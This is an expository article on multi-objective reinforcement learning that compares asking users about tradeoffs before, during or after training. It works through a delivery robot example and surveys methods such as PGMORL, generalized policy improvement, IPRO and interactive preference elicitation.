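# When to ask users about tradeoffs: during multi-objective training or after a front is learned

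## Multi-objective training and the three times to ask

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Most of its algorithms use a single reward, but many practical problems have several that conflict. For example, a delivery robot that drives faster drains its battery sooner, and a reservoir operator who stores more water for the irrigation season raises the risk of a flood. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps such quantities separate during training, so that a person can decide, with some knowledge of the options, how much of one to give up for another.

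That person is the user, whose preferences are unknown to the learner when training starts. The learner can train policies for the whole range of tradeoffs and let the user pick one at the end, but this uses computation on policies nobody will run. Or it can ask the user questions during training and concentrate on the tradeoffs the answers favour, but this works poorly if the answers are misleading.

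### Return vectors and the Pareto front

The standard formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) defines it by six components: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state, a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less, a distribution μ over starting states, and a reward function **R**. Only the reward function differs from the single-objective model. It outputs a vector of *d* numbers, one for each of the *d* ≥ 2 objectives.

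A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return vector is the expected discounted sum of the reward vectors it collects:

**V**^π = E[ **r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + … ]

Each entry in a policy's return vector is its average return on one objective. With a single objective, any two policies can be ranked by their returns. With two objectives, one policy may be better on speed but worse on energy, and we can't tell which is better overall from the return vectors alone.

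A utility function *u* ranks return vectors by turning each into one number, the user's satisfaction. The user doesn't need to be able to write this function down. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) assumes only that a person choosing from a set of options follows some underlying utility function. Under that assumption, the user's answer to a query such as "which of these two policies do you prefer?" gives information about *u*.

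The simplest utility function is linear: *u*(**V**) = *w*₁*V*₁ + … + *w*_d*V*_d, where the tradeoff weights *w* are non-negative and sum to one. Röpke's example is a traffic signal with two possible settings. One gives an average delay of 10 minutes per vehicle and a safety score of 9, and the other gives a delay of 8 minutes and a safety score of 7. With delay counted as negative, a weight of 0.3 on delay and 0.7 on safety gives utilities of 3.3 and 2.5, so the slower, safer setting is better. The faster setting becomes better once the weight on delay exceeds 0.5.

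Scoring a policy by its average returns suits some users better than others. Hayes and colleagues compare two commuters. One has a flexible employer, so early days make up for late ones, while the other pays a fine for every late arrival. The second commuter needs a policy with high utility on every trip, so the utility function has to be applied to each outcome before averaging. If the utility function is linear, applying it before or after averaging leads to the same policy.

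One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of return vectors that no other policy dominates. Hayes and colleagues assume that users always welcome more of any objective, other things equal, and the front contains a best choice for every such user. Röpke adds two settings to the traffic signal example, one with a 12-minute delay and a safety score of 7, the other with a 9-minute delay and a score of 7.5. The 12-minute setting is not on the front because the 8-minute setting is just as safe and quicker. The other three settings make up the front.

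A user with linear utility does not need the whole front. No choice of weights makes the 9-minute setting best, although no other setting dominates it. If the controller used the 10-minute and 8-minute settings half the time each, the delay would average 9 minutes and the safety score 8, which beats the 9-minute setting. Under linear utility, the value of this mixture is the average of the two settings' values, so at least one of them is as good as the mixture and therefore better than the 9-minute setting. The same argument rules out every point that lies inside the line between two others. The remaining points form the convex part of the front, which bulges outward. A set of policies that contains a best one for every choice of weights is a convex coverage set.

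This saving depends on the linear assumption, which is made mostly for convenience. Röpke cites empirical work on travellers, health economics and farming in which people's preferences are not linear. A traffic authority that caps delay at 9 minutes and then wants as much safety as possible would choose the setting that the convex coverage set leaves out. Hayes and colleagues explain that random mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set are enough to serve non-linear users too, as long as those users care about averages and accept a policy that involves chance. They note that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines.

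### Beforehand, during or afterwards

Operations researchers were sorting methods by when users state their preferences long before the question reached reinforcement learning. The first source is hard to identify, but surveys of multi-objective programming go back at least to *A review and evaluation of multiobjective programing techniques* (Cohon and Marks, 1975), which judged techniques for water resource planning by three criteria, including computational efficiency. *Multiple Objective Decision Making* (Hwang and Masud, 1979) clearly separated methods that use no preference information from those in which the user supplies it a priori, progressively or a posteriori. *Mathematical programming with multiple objectives* (Hwang, Paidy and colleagues, 1980) fitted about two dozen major methods into the same four categories. By 1984 the scheme had its familiar three-part form in *An Overview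 of Techniques for Solving Multiobjective Mathematical Programs*, which weighs the advantages and disadvantages of stating preferences before, during and after the optimization.

Asking beforehand takes the least effort when it works. The user states a utility function, the designer uses it to combine the objectives into one reward, and an ordinary single-objective algorithm can optimize that reward, at least if the function is linear. But users often cannot state the function. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a seriously ill patient who would have to say in advance how they would trade the chance of a cure against side effects, across all hypothetical combinations.

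Even a user with firm views may not be able to predict what a set of weights will produce. Hayes and colleagues observe that an engineer who wants twice the power output cannot get it just by doubling the reward for power, since weights and outcomes need not move in proportion. In practice the engineer guesses the weights, trains a policy, looks at the result and guesses again. Their cautionary example is a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. Researchers in an early study trained a controller on one combined reward and got acceptable results, but researchers in a later study tried several utility functions and found some better policies.

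When the user is asked after training, the learner first trains a set of policies that covers the front, or the convex part of it, and the user then chooses from that set. Hayes and colleagues distinguish two versions. In one, the utility function becomes explicit once training is over, for instance because market prices are now known. In the other, it never becomes explicit, and the user looks at the options and picks one. Either way, the user sees real alternatives before committing. Miettinen notes in *A Posteriori Methods* that producing the set usually takes a lot of computation and that a large set is hard to choose from.

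Asking during the process sits between these, and its advocates claim benefits beyond saving computation. According to Miettinen (1998), in *Interactive Methods*, users learn about the problem as they go, need no global preference structure in advance, and can have more confidence in a solution they helped to reach. Klein, Moskowitz and Ravindran tested some of these claims in an early study, *Comparative Evaluation of Prior versus Progressive Articulation of Preference in Bicriterion Optimization*. Using a quality control problem, they compared an interactive method based on paired comparisons with prior measurement of the utility function. They looked at ease of use, which solutions people preferred, and how much insight each method gave into the problem. They favoured a hybrid, with some assessment beforehand and an interactive procedure after it.

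Hayes and colleagues report that most reinforcement learning methods still elicit users' preferences either before or after learning. They credit Vamplew and colleagues (2011) with first proposing that users specify their preferences interactively during learning. This must mean first in reinforcement learning, since Hwang and Masud had a category for such methods three decades earlier. According to the guide, asking during learning lets users decide based on what the agent has discovered about the achievable tradeoffs. It also lets the agent settle on the user's preferences earlier, which matters when it is already at work while it learns.

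Q-steering is an early example of asking users about tradeoffs during training. The user names a target point, such as a certain average speed and average energy saving, and the agent switches between several base policies so that its average reward approaches the target. In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, the user sees a picture of the Pareto front and can move the target while learning continues.

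When a system asks the user also affects what training must produce. The taxonomy of Hayes and colleagues places interactive decision support alongside the case of a known utility function, because both require a single policy. If the system asks only after training, training must produce a whole set of policies.

### One budget for training and questions

*A Progressive Algorithm for Modeling and Solving Multiple-Criteria Decision Problems* (1986) addresses a forerunner of the planning problem. A decision maker has only some of the possible alternatives, and their utility function is not fully known. They pick a favourite from what is available, and the problem is to estimate how good it is and how likely it is that further alternatives would include a better one.

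In reinforcement learning, producing more alternatives requires more training, which costs money. Asking questions also costs money because it takes up the user's time. Suppose that both draw on one budget. At each step, the learner can spend a unit on either training a policy or asking a question. When the budget runs out, the user gets one policy, and success is measured by the user's utility from it. The quality of the other policies matters only if the user's wishes change later.

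It helps to split the possible loss in two. Let **V**\* be the return vector the user would like best among everything the agent could in principle achieve, **V**° the one the user would like best among the policies actually trained, and **V**′ the return vector of the policy deployed. Then

*u*(**V**\*) − *u*(**V**′) = [*u*(**V**\*) − *u*(**V**°)] + [*u*(**V**°) − *u*(**V**′)]

The left-hand bracket is the training shortfall, which occurs when the right policy does not exist yet or is only partly trained. The right-hand bracket is the selection error, which occurs when a better policy was available but the user got another one. Questions asked after training can reduce only the selection error, while questions asked during training can reduce both, because the answers also determine where the remaining training goes. A misleading answer during training can therefore increase the shortfall,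 and no later question will repair it if the training budget is already used up.

Asking beforehand and asking afterwards are the extreme cases of this scheme, with all queries at the start or all at the end. Any schedule in between needs a rule for when to pause training and ask.

### A delivery robot with five policies

In an invented example, a delivery robot has two objectives, speed and energy saved, each scored from 0 to 10, and five trainable policies. The user's utility is linear, with weight *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on energy saved.

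| Policy | Speed | Energy saved | Utility | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10*w* | above 0.8 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 4 + 5*w* | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 9 − 5*w* | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10*w* | below 0.2 |

Setting the utilities of neighbouring policies equal gives the last column. B overtakes C at *w* = 0.6, where 4 + 5*w* = 7, and A overtakes B at *w* = 0.8, where 10*w* = 4 + 5*w*. All five policies lie on the convex part of the front, so a learner without information about *w* cannot leave any of them out.

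The table also shows why stating weights beforehand is awkward, since few people could foresee from the weights how the policy will change. Any *w* from 0.61 to 0.79 gives policy B, but raising *w* to 0.81 gives policy A, which loses all the energy saving in exchange for one extra point of speed.

If the user compares B and C and prefers B, then *w* is above 0.6, so C, D and E cannot be the best choice for this user and need no further training. If the user prefers C, then *w* is below 0.6, which rules out only A and B.

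Suppose the training budget is 100 units and, for simplicity, the five policies learn separately. Without any questions, each policy gets 20 units. If the learner instead gives each policy 8 units and then asks the user to choose between B and C, an answer of B leaves 60 units to split between A and B, which brings each to 38. Asking a second question, about A and B, before spending those 60 units would settle the choice. A user with *w* = 0.7 prefers B again, so B ends up with 68 units. Asking the same two questions at the end of training would have identified B just as reliably, but B would have had only 20 units of training.

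The usual measures of a good front can also rank sets of policies very differently from the user's utility. One of the most common is hypervolume, the volume of the region of return space that a set of policies dominates, measured from some reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the five finished policies have a hypervolume of 65, A and B together have 36, and C alone has 49. But the user with *w* = 0.7 gets a utility of 7.5 from B, whether or not C, D and E exist, and only 7 from C.

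The elimination of three policies rests on two assumptions. The first is that the user judges B and C by their returns at the end of training, although the robot may perform quite differently after 8 units. The second is that the user's utility is linear. A user who collects a large subsidy once energy saved reaches 10, and otherwise cares only about speed, also prefers B to C, but the best policy for them is E.

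## What it costs to train tradeoffs nobody will choose

Of the five policies in the delivery robot example, a user with *w* = 0.7 wants only B. A learner that divides its training evenly among the five uses four fifths of it on policies this user will never run. That training may be useful if many people share the robot, but it is wasted if there is only one user. The waste is much larger with more objectives.

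### How the number of policies grows

The simplest way to cover all tradeoffs is with a grid. Let each weight be a multiple of 1/*H*, and train one policy for every combination of weights that sums to one. Choosing a combination is like handing out *H* identical units among *m* objectives, so the number of policies is

C(*H* + *m* − 1, *m* − 1) = (*H* + *m* − 1)! / (*H*! (*m* − 1)!)

| Objectives | Policies with *H* = 5 | Policies with *H* = 10 | Units per policy with *H* = 5 and a budget of 100 |
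|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 21 | 66 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 56 | 286 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 126 | 1,001 | 0.8 |

The training shortfall grows with either a coarse or a fine grid. A coarser grid leaves more training for each policy but may miss the one the user wants. With *H* = 2, the delivery robot's learner trains at *w* = 0, 0.5 and 1, and finds E, C and A. The user with *w* = 0.7 then gets a utility of 7 instead of the 7.5 that B would give. With *H* = 10, the grid finds all five policies, but it takes 11 training runs, and six of them only repeat a policy that another run has found.

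Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, point out that sampling weights for the objectives becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows, and that it can miss parts of the front. Their algorithm avoids sampling when there are finitely many states and actions and the transition probabilities and rewards are known. The front then lies on the surface of a many-sided solid whose corners are deterministic policies, and neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action taken in just one state. The algorithm finds one corner by ordinary optimization, evaluates the policies that differ from it in one state, keeps those on the front, and repeats.

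With five states and five actions, there are 3,125 deterministic policies, but each has only 20 neighbours to check. Finding another corner of the front therefore takes a round of evaluations instead of a new optimization. A robot that learns by trial and error has no table of transition probabilities, and its neural network has no short list of neighbours. Such learners need other ways to reduce the training each extra tradeoff requires.

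### Choosing which policy to train next

Prediction-guided multi-objective reinforcement learning (PGMORL) keeps separate policies but directs training to wherever it is expected to improve the front most. *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for simulated robots that walk, hop and swim.

PGMORL starts with a warm-up, in which it trains *n* random policies under *n* evenly spaced sets of weights. Early progress is too erratic to predict, and the warm-up gets the policies past that stage. The algorithm then works in generations, each with four steps:

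1. For each policy and each objective, fit a curve that predicts how much the objective would improve if training continued with weight *w* on it. The data come from earlier training of policies with similar returns.
2. Add the predicted improvements to the policy's current returns, for many candidate weights. This gives a predicted return vector for every pairing of a policy with a set of weights.
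3. Pick *n* pairings, one at a time, that most improve a score for the whole front. The score rewards hypervolume and penalizes sparsity, the average squared gap between neighbouring points.
4. Train the chosen pairings for a fixed number of iterations, record the results, and archive every policy that no other dominates.

The curve in the first step has four parameters, *A*, *a*, *b* and *c*:

Δ(*w*) = *A* (e^{*a*(*w*−*b*)} − 1) / (e^{*a*(*w*−*b*)} + 1) + *c*

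The curve is S-shaped because more weight on an objective should improve that objective more, but only up to a limit. A curve this simple can be fitted with little data, which matters because each policy has only a short training history.

After the last generation, PGMORL fills gaps in the front by averaging the network parameters of similar policies. On most of the test problems, these in-between policies had returns within 1% of their targets. PGMORL may therefore need no extra training to serve a user whose best tradeoff falls between two trained policies. The averaging only works within a family of similar policies, though, and the front for a two-legged walker split into four families with different gaits.

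Xu and colleagues gave every method the same number of simulation steps. On the walker, PGMORL reached a hypervolume of 4.82 million, 16% more than the 4.15 million reached by policies trained separately on fixed weights. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the gain was only 2%. On a humanoid, PGMORL tied with MOEA/D, an older approach that passes good solutions between neighbouring weights.

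These gains are averages over the front, and some users can still do badly. On the walker, PGMORL missed the fast, high-energy end of the front, which MOEA/D found. Policies heading there stall for a long time before they improve. Since PGMORL predicts future gains from past ones, it trains other policies instead. A user who cares mostly about speed would be better off with MOEA/D, despite its lower hypervolume. An interactive variant of PGMORL lets users steer the training towards the tradeoffs they care about.

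Methods that train separate policies have continued to improve. On a hopping robot with two objectives, *PA2D-MORL* (2026) scored 22.09 for front quality, compared with 20.73 for MOEA/D and 19.10 for PGMORL, whose results also varied much more between runs than PA2D-MORL's. The savings from clever selection evidently depend on the task and the implementation.

### Sharing experience between tradeoffs

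PGMORL's policies do not learn from each other's experience. Each policy keeps its own store of recent steps, according to the 2023 taxonomy *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*. Xu and colleagues suggested sharing this experience to make learning more efficient.

Sharing is possible because the robot's actions have the same effects whoever the user is. Suppose the delivery robot takes a step that earns 3 for speed and 1 for energy saved. That step is worth 2.4 to a user with *w* = 0.7 and 1.4 to a user with *w* = 0.2. The robot takes the step once, and the learner can use it under both weights. The benefit is limited because a robot that always drives slowly collects little information about driving fast.

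Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025), in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much it helps to share experience across weights. They started from CAPQL, which trains one network for all weights but uses each step only for the weights under which the robot took it. They then stored extra copies of each step with different weights attached. Some of the new weights were close to the originals, and others reflected what the robot had achieved over the whole episode.

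The extra copies raised hypervolume on five of six simulated robots and average utility on four, with 300,000 training steps on each robot. The largest gain was on a humanoid, where average utility rose from 323 to 1,613. On the half-cheetah, plain CAPQL had the higher hypervolume and about the same average utility. Where sharing extended the front, it also tended to leave wider gaps between policies. Shianifar and colleagues attribute this to the fixed training budget, since extending the front leaves less training for filling in the parts already reached.

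### One policy for every tradeoff

CAPQL's network is a preference-conditioned policy, π(*a* | *s*, **w**), which takes the tradeoff weights as input along with the state. During training, the learner keeps drawing new weights and rewards the policy according to them. Afterwards, the user can change the weights and get different behaviour immediately. Using a single policy makes sense because similar weights often call for similar behaviour. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) argues that training separate policies for them means learning much the same thing twice.

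Whether a single network can do this well is less clear. Under linear utility, the best policy can change abruptly, as the delivery robot's does when *w* passes 0.8. Xu and colleagues argued in 2020 that one continuous family of policies cannot represent a front effectively. They tested a general policy that gets a little extra training for each new set of weights. On the walker, its hypervolume was 2.10 million, less than half of PGMORL's.

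Recent theory is more encouraging. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) studies smooth Tchebycheff, a non-linear utility function that scores a return vector mainly by the objective that falls furthest short. The paper proves that, under this function, each set of weights has exactly one best return vector, and that a small change in the weights moves that vector only slightly. The proof applies to problems small enough to list every state in a table, and it excludes the most extreme preferences.

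The clearest practical evidence comes from *PCHC*, in which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for a humanoid robot to get up after a fall, with one weight on saving energy and another on resisting pushes. The network has five parts, called experts, and the weights determine how much each expert contributes to the robot's movements. The table gives the energy the robot used and how often it stayed standing after a strong push.

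| Weight on energy | Weight on resisting pushes | Energy used (joules) | Stayed standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 | 92% |
| 0 | 1 | 666 | 97% |

The conditioned policy with equal weights used less energy and stayed standing more often than a standard controller with no adjustable weights, which used 550 joules and stayed standing 69% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained separate policies for particular weights, and the conditioned policy performed about as well at those weights. Each policy trained for 12,000 iterations, so covering five tradeoffs separately would have taken five times as much training as the conditioned policy. Training ran on a single graphics card.

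*AMOR* (2025) applies the same approach to character control, drawing weights from the whole range, and *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies it to humanoid control.

However, the fallen humanoid result is for two objectives, and Li and colleagues say their method is mainly suited to two-objective tasks. Larger fronts are harder to learn. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, tested an early network of this kind on an artificial problem in which an agent walks down a branching tree to reach a fruit. Each fruit has different amounts of six nutrients and is the best choice for some set of weights. The network was close to optimal with 32 fruits, but with 128 fruits and the same number of training episodes, it found a smaller share of the best solutions and made larger errors for given weights.

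The objectives can pull the network's parameters in opposite directions. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how these conflicting updates can stall learning. To address this, its method stabilizes the learning signal for each objective separately and applies the preference weights only at a late stage.

Training on a wide range of weights can also reduce quality. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that language models given the weights in their prompt were easier to steer when the training weights came from a narrower range. If the same is true of robots, asking the user early could improve a conditioned policy even though it doesn't reduce the number of policies to train.

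### Reusing old policies for new weights

Generalized policy improvement gets new tradeoffs out of old policies without any training. For each old policy *i*, the learner stores an estimate **q**_i(*s*, *a*) of the return vector the policy would collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. When a user supplies new weights **w**, the learner scores each action using each old policy's estimates and takes the action with the highest score:

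π(*s*; **w**) = argmax_a max_i **w** · **q**_i(*s*, *a*)

If the estimates are accurate, the resulting policy is at least as good for the new weights as the best old policy. It can be better because it can draw on different old policies in different states. For example, a delivery robot might use a fast policy's estimates on open roads and a careful policy's estimates on hills.

Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization*, give a limit on how much utility this can lose compared with training a new policy:

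loss ≤ (2 / (1 − γ)) × (*r*_max × *D* + δ)

Here *r*_max is the size of the largest reward vector, *D* is the distance from the new weights to the nearest weights the learner has trained on, and δ is the error of the old policies at their own weights. The limit is loose. With γ = 0.99, *r*_max = 1, *D* = 0.1 and δ = 0, it allows a loss of 20 when the highest possible return is 100. But it shows that reuse is safest near weights the learner has already trained on.

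Alegre and colleagues also use the old policies to decide where to train next. Their algorithm, GPI-LS, considers only corner weights, where the best policy so far changes from one to another. An earlier theorem shows that the largest utility loss always occurs at one of these. GPI-LS picks the corner weight where generalized policy improvement should give the largest gain over the existing policies.

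Suppose the delivery robot's learner has found A and E, the best policies for the extreme weights. They tie at *w* = 0.5, where each gives a utility of 5, and training there finds C, which gives 7. The new ties are at *w* = 0.3 and 0.7, and training at those weights finds D and B. Four more runs, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, find nothing better, which proves that the convex coverage set is complete. The total is nine runs, compared with 11 for the *H* = 10 grid, which does not prove completeness.

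In practice, a training run may end before its policy is finished. Alegre and colleagues tested this by limiting each round of training to 4,000 steps on Deep Sea Treasure, a standard problem in which a submarine trades treasure value against travel time. A rival method, SFOLS, added unfinished policies to its set, which led it to choose poorly where to train next and left it with a worse set. Their method, GPI-LS, can keep improving unfinished policies, and it quickly reduced the largest loss for any weights to nearly zero.

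### Stopping before the front is complete

Stopping early can also save training, provided there is a known limit on how good the missing policies could be. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) presents Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which calculates this limit after every step. IPRO does not rely on linear weights, so it can also find the parts of the front that they miss.

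IPRO first trains a separate policy for each objective to maximize that objective alone. The best scores from these policies form an ideal point that no policy can exceed on any objective. This point and an estimate of the worst scores define a box that contains the whole front. IPRO then picks a point in the box, called a referent, and tries to train a policy that beats it on every objective.

If the attempt succeeds, IPRO can rule out everything the new policy dominates and everything that would beat the new policy on every objective. If it fails, IPRO rules out everything that would beat the referent on every objective, apart from improvements too small to matter. Any undiscovered policy must lie in the regions that remain, and the top corner of each region shows the best a policy could do there.

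In the delivery robot example, IPRO first trains A and E, so the ideal point is (10, 10). Scores cannot fall below zero, so the first referent is (0, 0). Suppose IPRO then searches for a policy that beats this referent and finds C, at (7, 7). The remaining regions have their top corners at (7, 10) and (10, 7), so after three policies it is certain that no undiscovered policy can beat C by more than 3 points on either objective. For the user with *w* = 0.7, further training could add at most 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and the true gain, from B, is 0.5.

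The designer sets a tolerance τ, and IPRO stops when the limit falls to τ or below. With a tolerance of 3, the robot's learner would stop at this point. With a tolerance of 2, it would train B and D as well. If the box is *k* tolerances wide in every direction, the number of steps in the worst case is

*k*^m − (*k* − 1)^m

With *k* = 10, that is 19 steps for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. A generous tolerance saves a lot of training, but the number of steps needed to learn the front still rises steeply with the number of objectives.

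The guarantee also assumes that a failed attempt means no better policy exists. With neural networks, the attempt may have failed only because training went badly. If a later policy shows that an earlier attempt should have succeeded, IPRO corrects its record, but it cannot detect the mistake without such a policy.

Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO with three training algorithms and measured how far the missing solutions were from the ones it found, so lower scores are better. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure that linear weights cannot fully solve, IPRO found the complete front in every run with two of the three algorithms. On Minecart, a mining problem with three objectives, its best score was 0.54, slightly worse than 0.42 for GPI-LS. On a robot arm task with four objectives, its best score was 2.84, much better than 8.5 for GPI-LS, but with the weakest of the three algorithms it scored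 15.02. IPRO tends to need more experience than other methods because it learns one solution at a time. To reduce the experience needed, Röpke and colleagues used a network that takes the referent as an input, much as a conditioned policy takes the weights.

### The cost of one further tradeoff

The case for asking early depends on how much training each additional tradeoff needs. If an answer rules out *n* tradeoffs that would each have needed another *c* units of training, it frees about *nc* units for the policies the user might want. The question is worth asking if the benefit to the user from those units outweighs the time and effort the question takes.

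When each tradeoff has its own policy, *c* is large. In the delivery robot example, the user's first answer came after each policy had received 8 of its 20 units. It ruled out three policies, which freed the 36 units they had left. With five objectives and the *H* = 5 grid, an answer that ruled out half the weights would save 63 training runs. *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes that MODPO, a 2024 method for language models, still trains a new policy for each set of weights.

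For a conditioned policy, *c* is harder to measure because all the tradeoffs share one training run. A designer can estimate it by training two copies with the same budget, one on the full range of weights and the other only on weights close to the user's. If the second copy is no better at the user's weights, *c* is close to zero, and the user may as well choose at the end. In a similar test, the humanoid experiment, the conditioned policy performed about as well as policies trained on a single set of weights. With four or five objectives, the network has to cover far more combinations of weights, so the gap could be much larger.

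## Asking after training, or once shortly before it ends

If training has covered the whole front, the user still has to find their favourite policy on it. They could read through all five of the delivery robot's policies, but a real front may have dozens of policies and ten or more objectives, which is too much for most people to compare at once.

### Choosing from a finished front

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, call this stage the selection phase. Their procedure starts when training is over and the learner has a return vector for every policy. It then repeats these steps:

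1. Show the user some return vectors and ask which they prefer.
2. Update a model of the user's utility function to fit the answers so far.
3. Use the model to pick another policy worth showing.
4. Stop when the user is satisfied, and deploy the policy they like best.

The questions ask for comparisons because people find it hard to put a number on their satisfaction, and the number can change with their mood. People also make mistakes in comparisons, so the model assumes that a user prefers **v**₁ to **v**₂ when

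*u*(**v**₁) + ε₁ > *u*(**v**₂) + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are random errors with a mean of zero. If two policies have almost the same utility, the answer could go either way. If one is much better, the user will nearly always choose it.

The utility model is a Gaussian process, which estimates the utility of every return vector and the uncertainty of that estimate. A user's answer about one policy also changes the estimates for policies with similar returns. The model isn't limited to weighted sums, so it can fit non-linear preferences.

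To pick the next policy, Zintgraf and colleagues use a standard score called expected improvement:

EI(**v**) = E[ max(*u*(**v**) − *u*_best, 0) ]

Here *u*_best is the utility of the best policy so far. If it is 7, a policy that certainly has a utility of 7.2 scores 0.2, while a policy equally likely to have a utility of 5 or 9 scores 1. The procedure shows the user the uncertain policy, since rejecting it takes only one more question.

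The model also uses the assumption that more of any objective is better. It starts with equal weights on all objectives and adds artificial comparisons, which the user never sees, with the best and worst conceivable return vectors. In simulations with five objectives, the equal weights helped at first but later hurt performance. The best version dropped them after five questions and kept the artificial comparisons throughout.

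Expected improvement scores one policy at a time, whereas *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) scores each question by how much the answer is expected to improve the policy the learner then recommends. Suppose the delivery robot's learner assigns equal probability to every *w* from 0 to 1. If it asks nothing, it should recommend C, which has an expected utility of 7. The table shows what one question would add.

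| Question | *w* at which the answer changes | Expected utility after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| B or D? | 0.5 | 7.75 |
| B or C? | 0.6 | 7.70 |
| A or B? | 0.8 | 7.40 |

Knowing *w* exactly would raise the expected utility to 8, so a single question about B and D achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

### Comparing pairs or ranking a list

Zintgraf and colleagues tested several types of question. In pairwise comparison, the user chooses between two policies, then compares the winner with a new policy in the next question. In ranking, the user inserts each new policy into a sorted list. In clustering, the user picks a favourite and sorts the rest into groups, such as good and bad.

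With simulated users, pairwise comparison led to the lowest utility, especially when the answers contained large errors. Ranking generally did best, probably because it also shows how the user orders the rejected options, which helps in choosing what to show next.

The researchers then recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose among job offers that differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation. They gave participants a written description of what to value, so that the choices could be scored. Participants had one minute for each type of question, and in that time answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 questions of each of the other types.

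All three question types led to similar utility, so the advantage of ranking in the simulations did not carry over to people. Participants most often named ranking as their favourite, although slightly more of them found it too much effort. They most often felt understood when answering pairwise questions, and they liked clustering least. Because everyone was following a description, the study shows that people can answer such questions quickly, but not that their answers would lead them to the job they want for themselves.

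A test with the city of Amsterdam used real preferences. The researchers simulated 256 settings for the traffic signals in one of the city's busiest areas and measured 11 objectives, covering delays and queues for different directions and road users. Removing the dominated settings left 75. Two of the city's traffic experts then used the tool until they were satisfied.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
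| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Time on pairwise questions | 4 min 6 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time on ranking questions | 1 min 43 s | 6 min 14 s |

Each expert needed less than nine minutes in total, and both preferred ranking. They arrived at the same setting with ranking but at different ones with pairwise questions, so at least one expert must have chosen a different setting depending on the type of question. A user can therefore end up with the wrong policy even when the front is finished.

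### Ruling out policies without asking

If utility is linear, the learner can work out many of the user's answers without asking. *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, 2016) applies this to decision problems whose designer knows what kinds of reward each action brings but not how much each kind is worth. In its example, cycling is sporting and visiting an exhibition is artistic, and people differ in how much they value each.

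Their method first computes an approximation of the non-dominated set, without any questions. It can do this by calculation because the transition probabilities are known. For each user, it then compares the return vectors in the set, using the cheapest check that gives an answer:

1. If one vector dominates the other, it wins.
2. If one vector is at least as good for all the weights that fit the user's earlier answers, it wins. A linear program, a standard kind of optimization, can check this.
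3. Otherwise, ask the user, and discard the weights that do not fit the answer.

For example, once the delivery robot's user has chosen B over C, the second check rules out D and E without asking another question. To choose a question, the method draws 1,000 random sets of weights from those still possible and finds the pair of vectors that splits them most evenly.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared this with interactive value iteration, in which one user answers questions while the algorithm computes a policy for them. They used random problems with 128 states and five actions, and 50 simulated users. The error is the difference in utility between the user's best policy and the one the user got.

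| Kinds of reward | Method | Questions per user | Error | Seconds of computing for 50 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Set first | 2.5 | 0.0035 | 100 |
| 2 | Asking during | 17.8 | 0.0033 | 502 |
| 3 | Set first | 16.0 | 0.149 | 14,567 |
| 3 | Asking during | 42.2 | 0.142 | 350 |
| 4 | Set first | 15.7 | 0.519 | 5,689 |
| 4 | Asking during | 67.8 | 0.493 | 265 |

The figure of 5,689 seconds includes the time to compute the set, which the published total leaves out.

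Asking afterwards reached about the same accuracy with far fewer questions. Interactive value iteration has to ask the user whenever it cannot rank two intermediate results, including results that turn out not to matter. Asking during the process can therefore take more of the user's time, even when it uses less computation.

With two kinds of reward, computing the set first saves computing time from the seventh user onwards. With three or four, it never does, because searching the finished set for each user takes longer than a full run of interactive value iteration. With three kinds of reward and 50 users, computing the set first takes about 11 extra seconds of computing for each question it avoids. That is worthwhile if the user's time is valuable, but a robot that learns by trial and error would need many training runs to produce the set.

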